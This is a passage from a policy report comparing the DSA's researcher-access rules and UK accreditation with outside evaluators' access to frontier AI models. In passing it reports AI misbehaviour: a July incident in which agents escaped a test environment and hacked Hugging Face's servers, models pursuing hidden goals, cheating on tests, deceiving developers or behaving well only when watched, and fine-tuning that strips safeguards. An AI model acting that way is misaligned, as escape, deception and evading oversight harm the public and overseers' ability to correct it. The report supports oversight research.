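These steps follow the "Five Safes", a framework that the Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. Many data services use its principles to provide safe access, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which monitors official statistics. The table compares the principles with the EU's rules for vetted researchers.

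| Principle | Question | EU counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Can the researchers be trusted with the data? | Affiliation and independence, with no compulsory training |
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Purpose, necessity and publication |
| Safe settings | Does the environment prevent misuse? | Security condition and access modalities |
| Safe data | How easily could someone identify a person? | Proportionality and pseudonymisation |
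| Safe outputs | Could the published results expose anyone? | Case by case, with no compulsory check |

Data services weigh the five together, so a stricter setting can make up for more revealing data. Parts of the framework are becoming dated. In *Public engagement and social licence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation calls it widely recognised but notes that the UK Statistics Authority is looking into whether to update it.

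British accreditation adds a separate decision about the person, which carries over to later projects, though each project still needs approval. If the 103 prospective applicants in the Irish survey had filed all 602 applications they expected to make, coordinators would have had to check affiliations at least 602 times. A standing accreditation scheme would check each of the 103 people once and could then concentrate on the projects.

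Standing status would also have helped with several problems researchers have met under Article 40. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team would have learned about its untranslated documents before writing a research proposal. A colleague who joined late would have to be added to the project but not vetted from the beginning. An already accredited peer reviewer could see the data without new vetting, if the rules allowed it.

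The scheme could sensibly assess a researcher's identity, training and past conduct once every five years, but independence is harder to settle for that long. Whether a researcher has a conflict of interest depends on which platform they study, and it can change when they take a consulting job, so the scheme would have to check for conflicts with each project.

The model is also biased towards statistics. A legal scholar who wants to read TikTok's moderation guidelines does not need a test on small cell counts and might not meet the experience requirement. If ministers copied the criteria unchanged, they would admit the bank's data analyst but exclude many people who study platforms' rules.

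Stronger sanctions are an advantage of the British approach. In the EU, a coordinator can only end a researcher's access, whereas unlawful disclosure of personal information under the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 can bring up to two years in prison. Criminal liability makes individuals answerable for the data even without a powerful employer, and the need for such accountability is the strongest reason for the EU's affiliation test. The comparison is limited, however, because the Act lets public bodies share data but does not compel them, so accreditation has not had to work against a company that wants to refuse.

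### What the companies object to

Companies raised three main concerns with Ofcom. They said they already publish information voluntarily and are busy complying with new duties under the Online Safety Act. They also said that sharing data about individuals puts users' privacy and their own business at risk, and that handling requests takes staff and money.

Researchers answer the first point by describing what the voluntary information lacks. Orben and colleagues cite court documents indicating that companies knew their products caused harm while outsiders could not see the research. In her foreword, Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords and longtime campaigner for children's rights online, objects to letting companies "mark their own homework" on safety. Transparency reports cannot meet that objection because the company chooses what to count.

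The privacy concern is more substantial, and the researchers partly concede it. They say they need individual records but propose to study the most sensitive ones in a secure repository. On cost, they argue that one intermediary would replace many separate negotiations and spare companies from checking applicants. Ofcom agrees that this could ease the burden on services, although it expects an intermediary to be expensive. Companies may prefer the present arrangement, because section 154A allows ministers to charge services for the intermediary.

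Companies may resist even a well-designed scheme. In October 2026 Meta, TikTok and X were challenging Ofcom's requests for detailed figures on content moderation, according to a Reuters report cited in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). Ofcom has statutory powers to demand information. A new intermediary would start with less authority, so the sections of the regulations on notices, fines and appeals will matter as much as those on eligibility. There is also diplomatic pressure. Smith describes a perception among American politicians that British and European online safety laws reach too far beyond their borders.

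### Where the rules stand

Ministers have repeatedly called researcher access a priority. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked when the government would publish the outcome of its consultation on section 154A. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied on 30 March that no consultation had yet been published, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was designing a framework with Ofcom, researchers and services (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026).

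In June the Taskforce saw "little visible progress". On 8 September Boutopoulou still described the consultation as forthcoming, and it appears not to have opened by early December.

Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, now speaks for the government on online safety, and the work on researcher access has presumably moved to her department too. The reorganisation left some gaps in responsibility. In October the House of Commons' Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (2026), in *AI and copyright*, asked the minister for online safety, Ian Murray, which department was now in charge of that subject.

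The new ministers have been working on other measures. In the statement recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), Nandy promised a law requiring protections against nude images on children's devices. A ban on social media for under-16s is also coming. In November, Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026) announced changes to four of Ofcom's codes and a new one on technology for detecting illegal content. *The Online Safety Act*, written by Woodhouse (2026) for the House of Commons Library, estimates that the existing Act will not be fully in operation until mid-2027.

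A House of Lords inquiry into the Act has shown why independent data would be useful to the government. On 3 November the chair told witnesses that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began. The Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) records several explanations. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister, suggested that harms may be multiplying as fast as the law reduces them, and also blamed Ofcom for using its powers too cautiously. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped devise the Act's approach, thought it too early to judge. Their opening answers dealt with Ofcom's caution, not researchers' access, but records of what children saw before and after the duties began could test Wright's suggestion that harms are multiplying.

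The longer ministers wait, the more of that evidence may disappear, because services do not keep every log indefinitely. Even if ministers started promptly, researchers would not get data quickly. After a consultation, officials would have to draft the regulations, both Houses would have to approve them, and an intermediary would need staff and secure systems. The EU opened its portal almost three years after the DSA entered into force in November 2022. If the UK began consulting early in 2027 and moved at the same speed, its first researchers could apply around the end of 2029.

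## Who gets access to frontier AI models now

Outsiders who want to examine a frontier AI model, one of the most capable in existence, have no equivalent of Article 40. The developer usually decides who gets access and what they can see. Governments have negotiated access for their own testers, and EU law now lets the European Commission demand it. From the start of 2027, vetted researchers will be able to request data about ChatGPT.

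### What each level of access shows

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. When someone sends a query, the computer combines the text with the weights to produce intermediate values called activations, then turns these into an answer. As safeguards, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run filters that block some questions and answers.

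| What the outsider can do | What this can show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Send queries to the released product | How the model treats ordinary users, and whether clever wording gets past the safeguards | What the model could do without safeguards |
| Query a version without safeguards | Dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking | Why the model answers as it does |
| Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples | How easily extra training removes safeguards or brings out abilities | What happens inside the model |
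| Read activations | Signs of something the model does not write, such as a suspicion that it is being tested | How training produced it |
| Hold the weights | All of the above, without the developer watching | The developer's own tests, plans and filters |
| Read internal documents and question staff | Whether the company's public claims match what it knew | Whatever nobody recorded or mentions |

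Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often show users only a summary, so external evaluators have to negotiate for the raw text. The raw text can reveal that a model plans to cheat on a test, but it may not include everything that affects the model's answer.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Queries to the released version would not have revealed how easily fine-tuning could remove its safeguards.

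In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. With only one team in the query-only group, this is limited evidence that greater access made the difference. The experiment also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

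The danger of sharing a model also depends on the kind of access. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards and pass the copy on, while someone who can only send queries has no copy to alter or share. Some developers, such as DeepSeek in China, publish their weights, so anyone can study those models without permission. Companies that keep their weights secret seldom share them with outsiders.

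### Who decides

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who can get access | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' research programmes | Researchers with a suitable project | The developer | None |
| Evaluation contracts | Organisations and staff the developer accepts | The developer | The contract |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's own testers | The developer, by agreement | None |
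| US pre-release framework | Government testers | Unclear, because the terms are unpublished | Officially voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission staff and experts it appoints | European Commission | Commission's powers apply since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | "Adequately qualified" external evaluators | The developer | Developers choose whether to sign |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody by right | The developer | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
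| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody by right | The developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Developers' programmes and contracts

Anyone with an account can query a commercial model, but the terms of use normally forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give researchers free credits for queries. Applicants describe a project, and the company decides whether to support it. Freelance researchers who could not pass the DSA's affiliation test can apply, but refused applicants have no regulator to complain to.

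Developers give closer access to external evaluators under contract. METR, a US non-profit, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, are among the best known. OpenAI says external assessments protect against self-confirmation.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let external evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the organisations' tasks.

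| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | Saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
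| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, raw reasoning and selected tests |
| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training by studying the inside of models | Model internals |

These evaluators see far more than ordinary researchers do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce staff spending six weeks on site from early December, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

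Transluce's terms with OpenAI are the clearest published example of how a developer vets outsiders. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The evaluators may ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace.

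The DSA sets similar conditions on security and independence, but a coordinator applies them. A developer that screens for conflicts has good reason to worry about evaluators' ties to its rivals, but much less reason to worry about their ties to itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also has rules on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

At least two of the four have ties to OpenAI. Apollo Research has published joint research with the company, which would count as an industry tie under the method that Bak-Coleman and colleagues applied to social media papers. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Past collaboration doesn't show bias, and few people without it would know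 how to examine these models. But nobody independent of OpenAI had to decide whether the ties mattered.

OpenAI also has some control over what the public learns:

- It may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board-level body, will receive the complete findings.
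- It may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo Research can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators can establish it independently.

Both organisations may explain publicly how such limits affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined, which applicants can't learn from the DSA portal because it omits refusals. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication, under general principles for outside assessors that it published in September.

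Critics say the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

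OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but agrees that they do not meet Altman's commitment. His view seems right, because an evaluator needs a model's raw reasoning and copies saved during training to find out whether it behaves well only when watched. The restrictions on conversation are more of an obstacle to learning what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the agreement, warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their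 findings little weight.

Research done under contract can still produce uncomfortable findings. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, this raised concern about AI building more powerful AI and prompted calls for regulation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 there was a dispute at OpenAI over how employees may communicate with an external evaluator. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report of 9 October, gives both sides.

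OpenAI said it fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and did not specify what the three had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI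 fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI has not described the breach, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The company may have wanted Korbak to talk to METR and still had a legitimate objection to something he shared, or it may have used a confidentiality rule to punish him for being candid.

The researchers also wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was justified in dismissing them, because employees who do not know what they are allowed to share will say less to evaluators. Outsiders depend on such openness. The academics in Meta's election study, for example, learned of some useful data only through a chance remark. The approved lists in the November pilots at least tell employees which conversations are allowed, though they also let OpenAI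 choose whom the evaluators hear from first.

Before the dismissals, a US senator had questioned how much METR could see. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had supplied data for only a limited period, and whether it had denied any requests from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation working on the incident. The questions do not establish that OpenAI withheld anything, but they show a weakness of access by contract, since the evaluator has no authority to appeal to if the company refuses.

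### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Outside researchers take part by joining its staff or working for it under contract. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so developers decide what it receives, and they have sometimes given it broad access. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute's testers had used versions of its models that did not refuse requests, and that the testers could switch some safeguards on and off.

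The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), published in November, reports that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. By comparison, the DSA requires national coordinators to act free from outside influence when they vet researchers.

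An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Developers therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with the framework, even though it is voluntary.

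The US government finished its framework for testing AI models in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models the government tests, which testers it uses, or what happens when a test finds a problem. Applicants under Article 40, by contrast, can read the conditions they must meet.

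The American approach also relies on private auditors. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation based on independent audits and internal controls. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Because the companies do the hiring, they choose who examines them. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

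### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the DSA, contains the strongest power to get access to a closed model. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses.

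The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, including members of a scientific panel set up under Article 68. Panel members must have current expertise in AI, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. This independence test is broader than the DSA's, which applies project by project. For example, a consultant to Google could perhaps study TikTok as a vetted researcher but could not sit on the panel.

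The panel can alert the Commission to a risk and ask it to obtain information from a developer. Individual members have no right to test a model to pursue their own research questions. Article 92 helps an academic with a research idea only if the Commission wants the same investigation.

The AI Act also uses "systemic risk" differently from the DSA, to mean large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models rather than the everyday online harms on the DSA's list. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, developers must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

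Developers can sign the Code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign when it came out, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter asks signatories to have qualified external evaluators test their models, as well as testing them internally. Evaluators qualify if they have:

- expertise in the relevant risk and experience in testing models;
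- suitable protection for information;
- an agreement to keep commercial secrets, if they need to see any.

The Code doesn't require evaluators to hold a university post, and a freelancer with the right record could qualify. Developers choose their own evaluators. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

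After release, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable model versions for research on systemic risk, and must publish the criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. This arrangement is the closest thing in AI to an open application procedure. As with the DSA's route for public data, the company under study reads the applications, and X's handling of DSA requests showed that a company can use that role to obstruct research.

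### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how much external evaluators were involved, but they may report that none were.

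The law gives external evaluators no access. It does bar developers from punishing employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This rule does not cover disclosures to external evaluators such as METR, so those would need some other legal protection.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates a new office in the state's financial regulator. It also gives outside researchers no way to apply to test a model.

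### ChatGPT under Article 40

ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to fall under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the services four months from notification to comply, so the duties begin around 1 January 2027. A researcher who applies in the first week of January should have a decision by late April if the Irish coordinator meets its 80-working-day deadline.

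It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users of the search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls these only "a slice" of the total, and many conversations never use web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the functions. Quintais, quoted by The Next Web, says that ChatGPT also resembles a publisher of its own content, a role the DSA did not anticipate.

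OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's chat function is like Snapchat's messaging, which falls outside a designation that covers only Snapchat's social networking. But Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may be such a system. This is persuasive for conversations that mix search and chat. If a user asks for advice about a headache and ChatGPT searches the web only for the third answer, a researcher needs the first two to understand what the user relied on.

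Vermeulen and Lemoine also write that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written summaries reduce visits to news sites. Weller still knew of no approvals in mid-September, so they may have meant only that AlgorithmWatch had applied. A similar study of which news sources ChatGPT cites would fit the purpose test, since Article 34(1) includes media pluralism.

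What researchers can get from OpenAI depends on how broadly the coordinator interprets the word "data". Chat logs are data under any interpretation, and resemble the viewing histories on the Commission's list of examples. But requests for them raise a proportionality problem, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, relationships and crimes. For the study of news sources, researchers could instead request weekly counts of the sites that ChatGPT cited in each country, which would reveal nothing about individual users. A study of how ChatGPT responds to teenagers who mention self-harm would need conversations, and probably a secure processing environment run by a third party.

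Experiment results also count as data, since the Commission's examples include A/B tests. If OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT and found that the more flattering one kept people talking for longer, a vetted researcher could ask for that comparison. Access to safety tests that OpenAI ran on the underlying model before putting it into ChatGPT is less certain. OpenAI could argue that those tests concern the model rather than the search service, but a researcher could answer that they show how well the company's measures against risk work, which Article 40(4) expressly covers.

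The hardest question is whether "data" includes the model itself. Recital 96 of the DSA supports a broad meaning, since it mentions "training data and algorithms" among the things regulators may request. But Article 72 separately lets the Commission order access to "databases and algorithms", while Article 40(4) gives researchers access only to "data". The narrower reading, which would exclude model weights, seems more likely to prevail. Even on the broad reading, OpenAI could object that releasing the weights would create a serious security vulnerability, and few studies of systemic risk would need them.

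Researchers are more likely to want a fixed version of the model that they can query thousands of times, because OpenAI may change the public version during a study. Article 40 probably doesn't provide that access either, because it covers data the company already has, not answers the model has yet to generate. Article 40(12) may help a little if it lets researchers automate queries to the public product, as the Commission's decision against X let them scrape public pages, but that extension is untested.

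Vetted researchers could therefore see how people use ChatGPT but could not run tests on the model. The external evaluators in OpenAI's pilots, by contrast, can test unreleased models, but Transluce's published terms cover transcripts from training and evaluation, not conversations with ChatGPT's users.

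## What model access should copy and what it should avoid

A law on access to AI models could build on Article 40 of the DSA, which already covers most of the issues such a law would need to settle, including who may apply, who decides and what the company may object to. But some of its rules have worked badly even for platforms, and others depend on facts about platforms that are not true of AI models.

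The most important differences between platform data and frontier models are the risks they pose and how fast they change. Platform data describe people, so a leak mainly threatens users' privacy, whereas someone could misuse or steal a frontier model. A record of what teenagers saw last spring is worth studying for years, but a developer may replace a model within months.

### The danger grows with the depth of access

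*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a middle option between publishing a model and withholding it, in which outsiders use the model through an online service that the developer controls. Bucknall and Trager (2023) applied the idea to outside research. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels. Black-box access allows only queries, grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a partial view of the model's workings, and white-box access gives a full view.

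The table adapts these levels. The checks in the last column are suggestions that follow from the dangers.

| What the outsider gets | Main danger | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released product | Little beyond what any customer could do | None in advance, only rules of conduct |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | Help with a cyberattack or a weapon | Identity, track record, logged accounts |
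| Fine-tuning, and the probability the model gave each word | A harmful variant; clues to the model's design | The same, plus a check for ties to rival developers |
| A view of activations | Reconstruction of parts of the model | An accredited organisation, working on site or through a controlled interface |
| A copy of the weights | Permanent loss of control over the model | No access by right |

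Outside researchers want more than the ability to query a model because queries can miss problems. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued this in 2024, and Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, repeat it. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. But the evidence that white-box access, which lets researchers examine a model's internals, works better comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried it on a closed model. Goodfire's work on the internals of OpenAI's models, announced in November, may begin to provide that evidence.

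Developers have reasons for keeping access narrow. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

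The DSA lets a researcher in São Paulo qualify on the same terms as one in Berlin. A law on model access could probably do the same only for the upper rows of the table, because governments worry about foreign access. Export controls, for example, may forbid a company to show certain information to foreign nationals, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

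These concerns justify stricter checks for deeper access, but they don't justify limiting researchers to queries. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer grey-box access without significant security risk, because the model stays on the developer's servers.

Under controlled access, the host can watch researchers work, just as a platform can when it runs their secure environment. This can spoil a test of an AI model, since a developer that sees the questions could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want environments that protect the developer's secrets and also hide the evaluator's work from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software of this kind, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

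### A right instead of permission

The argument for giving outsiders a legal right has three premises:

1. A company that can refuse access will sometimes do so because the findings might hurt it.
2. Those findings matter to people outside the company.
3. The law can let outsiders in without creating a greater danger than the ones they would uncover.

X's treatment of its applicants supports the first premise for platforms, but the evidence on AI developers is more mixed. Anthropic has let METR publish its own risk assessments and has given six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, though no law requires it. But *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest work. It also reports a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's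 employees helped applicants get into its programmes. That impression came from informal conversations among people already doing such research, so it is more a reason for distrust than a measure of favouritism.

The second premise is hard to dispute for systems with hundreds of millions of users. The third is true of queries and of a developer's own test results, but it becomes doubtful as access deepens, and it is false for copies of the weights. A leaked copy can't be recalled, and the harm would not be limited to the people who took part in the study.

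A legal minimum could also become the most access that developers offer. A developer that now gives METR employee-like access might reduce it to whatever the law required. The law could lower that risk by setting only a minimum and leaving companies free to agree to more.

A law on model access should not copy the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm inside the company that built it, before the company has any customers. They mention Safe Superintelligence, a developer that does not prioritize selling products. California's thresholds for computing power and revenue fit better, although the revenue threshold would also miss a company with nothing to sell.

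A right of access also needs funding, or it would mainly help evaluators whom developers already pay or support. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a limited audit lasting a few weeks or months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper one costs $1 million or more. Few universities could pay that for one study, though most academic projects would be much narrower than an audit. One remedy would be a levy on developers, with an independent body distributing the money.

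The case for copying the right of access is strong for queries and safety-test results. It is moderate for deeper access, where it depends on the quality of the vetting. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want audits throughout the industry, do not settle on a general legal mandate. They recommend that governments start by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy.

### Who should decide

The law should copy the DSA's use of an outside body to decide who gets access if companies should not choose their own examiners and a neutral body can choose them competently. The case against companies choosing their own examiners is no weaker for AI. Brundage and colleagues observe that letting companies pick their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

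Competent vetters are harder to find. Many people who understand frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them. A general regulator like a Digital Services Coordinator would struggle to judge whether a proposed test of a model's hacking skills was sound or dangerous. Governments that buy AI systems, or compete over them, are not fully neutral either.

Longpre and colleagues would leave it to universities and non-profits to approve their own researchers, give them access through the organisation's account with the developer, and answer for any misuse. They cite a similar arrangement in which the University of Michigan controls access to data from Meta's 2020 election study. They admit that the plan would fail if developers worked only with a few friendly organisations, and suggest starting with the partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme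 that shares computing resources with researchers.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a specialised non-profit whose standards governments would approve. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise financial auditors. The new body would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw credentials from those who fell short. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's co-authors, and established evaluators would gain from a credential that newcomers lack. The proposal partly guards against this by reserving a significant number of board seats for people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

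*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, takes a weaker position. It asks companies to use evaluators that they do not own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on the findings. These are good conditions, but a company could still decide whether to invite back an evaluator that met all of them.

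The part of Article 40 most worth copying is that someone outside the company decides who gets access. It is much less clear whether that should be a network of universities or a single specialised body. A network suits query access, which should be open to many people, while a specialised body suits the few teams that need to see inside a model.

### What the company may object to

Article 40(5) lets a platform object only if it lacks the data or if access would put security or secrets at risk. A short list of grounds stops a company from inventing reasons and gives whoever rules on the objection something definite to check. Both benefits would carry over to access to AI models, provided the permitted grounds don't cover almost every request.

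Nearly any request for a model without safeguards creates some vulnerability, so a developer could object on security grounds every time. A law on model access would need the European Commission's test for such claims even more than the DSA does. That test weighs the danger against the safeguards on access. The law should also keep the ban on automatic refusals for commercial reasons.

Rules for model access should change the DSA's bar on objections to the researcher. An AI developer may know that an applicant recently took a job with a rival or tried to copy a model, and model theft is now one of the main dangers. The developer should be able to send such evidence to whoever decides the application before it is approved, with a copy to the applicant, but should have no veto.

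Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. This sanction is quick and cheap because it needs no court. With these changes, the case for copying a closed list of grounds for refusal is fairly strong.

### Timing: a 33-week procedure and a model replaced after five months

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, in November. Suppose the law had copied the DSA's timetable and an evaluator had applied for access on 9 June.

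| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 released; evaluator applies | 9 June |
| Deadline for a decision | 29 September |
| End of a dispute that uses every stage | Late January 2027 |
| Fable 5.2 released | November |

If Anthropic had accepted the request at once, the evaluator would have had perhaps six weeks with the current model. If the request had gone through a full dispute, the evaluator would have received a model that Anthropic had already replaced. Testing before release, when a finding could still delay or change the product, would have been impossible.

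The tests themselves take much less time than vetting. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, while a coordinator has 80 working days to vet an application. Developers have allowed less. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is usually enough to find obvious weaknesses but not to design new tests.

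Speed matters less for research on techniques, such as whether fine-tuning removes safeguards, because the findings may well apply to the next model too. These researchers mainly need the model to stay the same while they work. Longpre and colleagues list continued access to an unchanging version among researchers' needs. The law could require developers to keep replaced versions available for a year or two, though running old models uses expensive hardware.

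For everything else, the law should separate vetting evaluators from granting them access, which Article 40 combines. Checking an evaluator's identity, record and security practices is slow, but it can happen before any particular model exists. The decider would then only have to match an approved evaluator with a level of access, which should take days. If the developer objected to deeper access, the evaluator could start with the undisputed level.

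Faster decisions could let in the wrong people, so the check on each applicant has to be thorough. Speed also doesn't prevent findings from going out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want each report to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions change. An evaluator's approval, by contrast, should cover the developer's later versions, so that the evaluator doesn't have to reapply after every release.

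### What the public should learn

The DSA's portal will publish an overview of every approved request. This helps later applicants and lets the public see whether the system works, with almost no downside. Publishing overviews of approved requests for AI model access would have the same benefits. The downside could be greater, because an overview might reveal an unreleased model or point attackers towards a weakness, but whoever decides on the request could hold the overview back until the model is out or the developer has fixed the problem.

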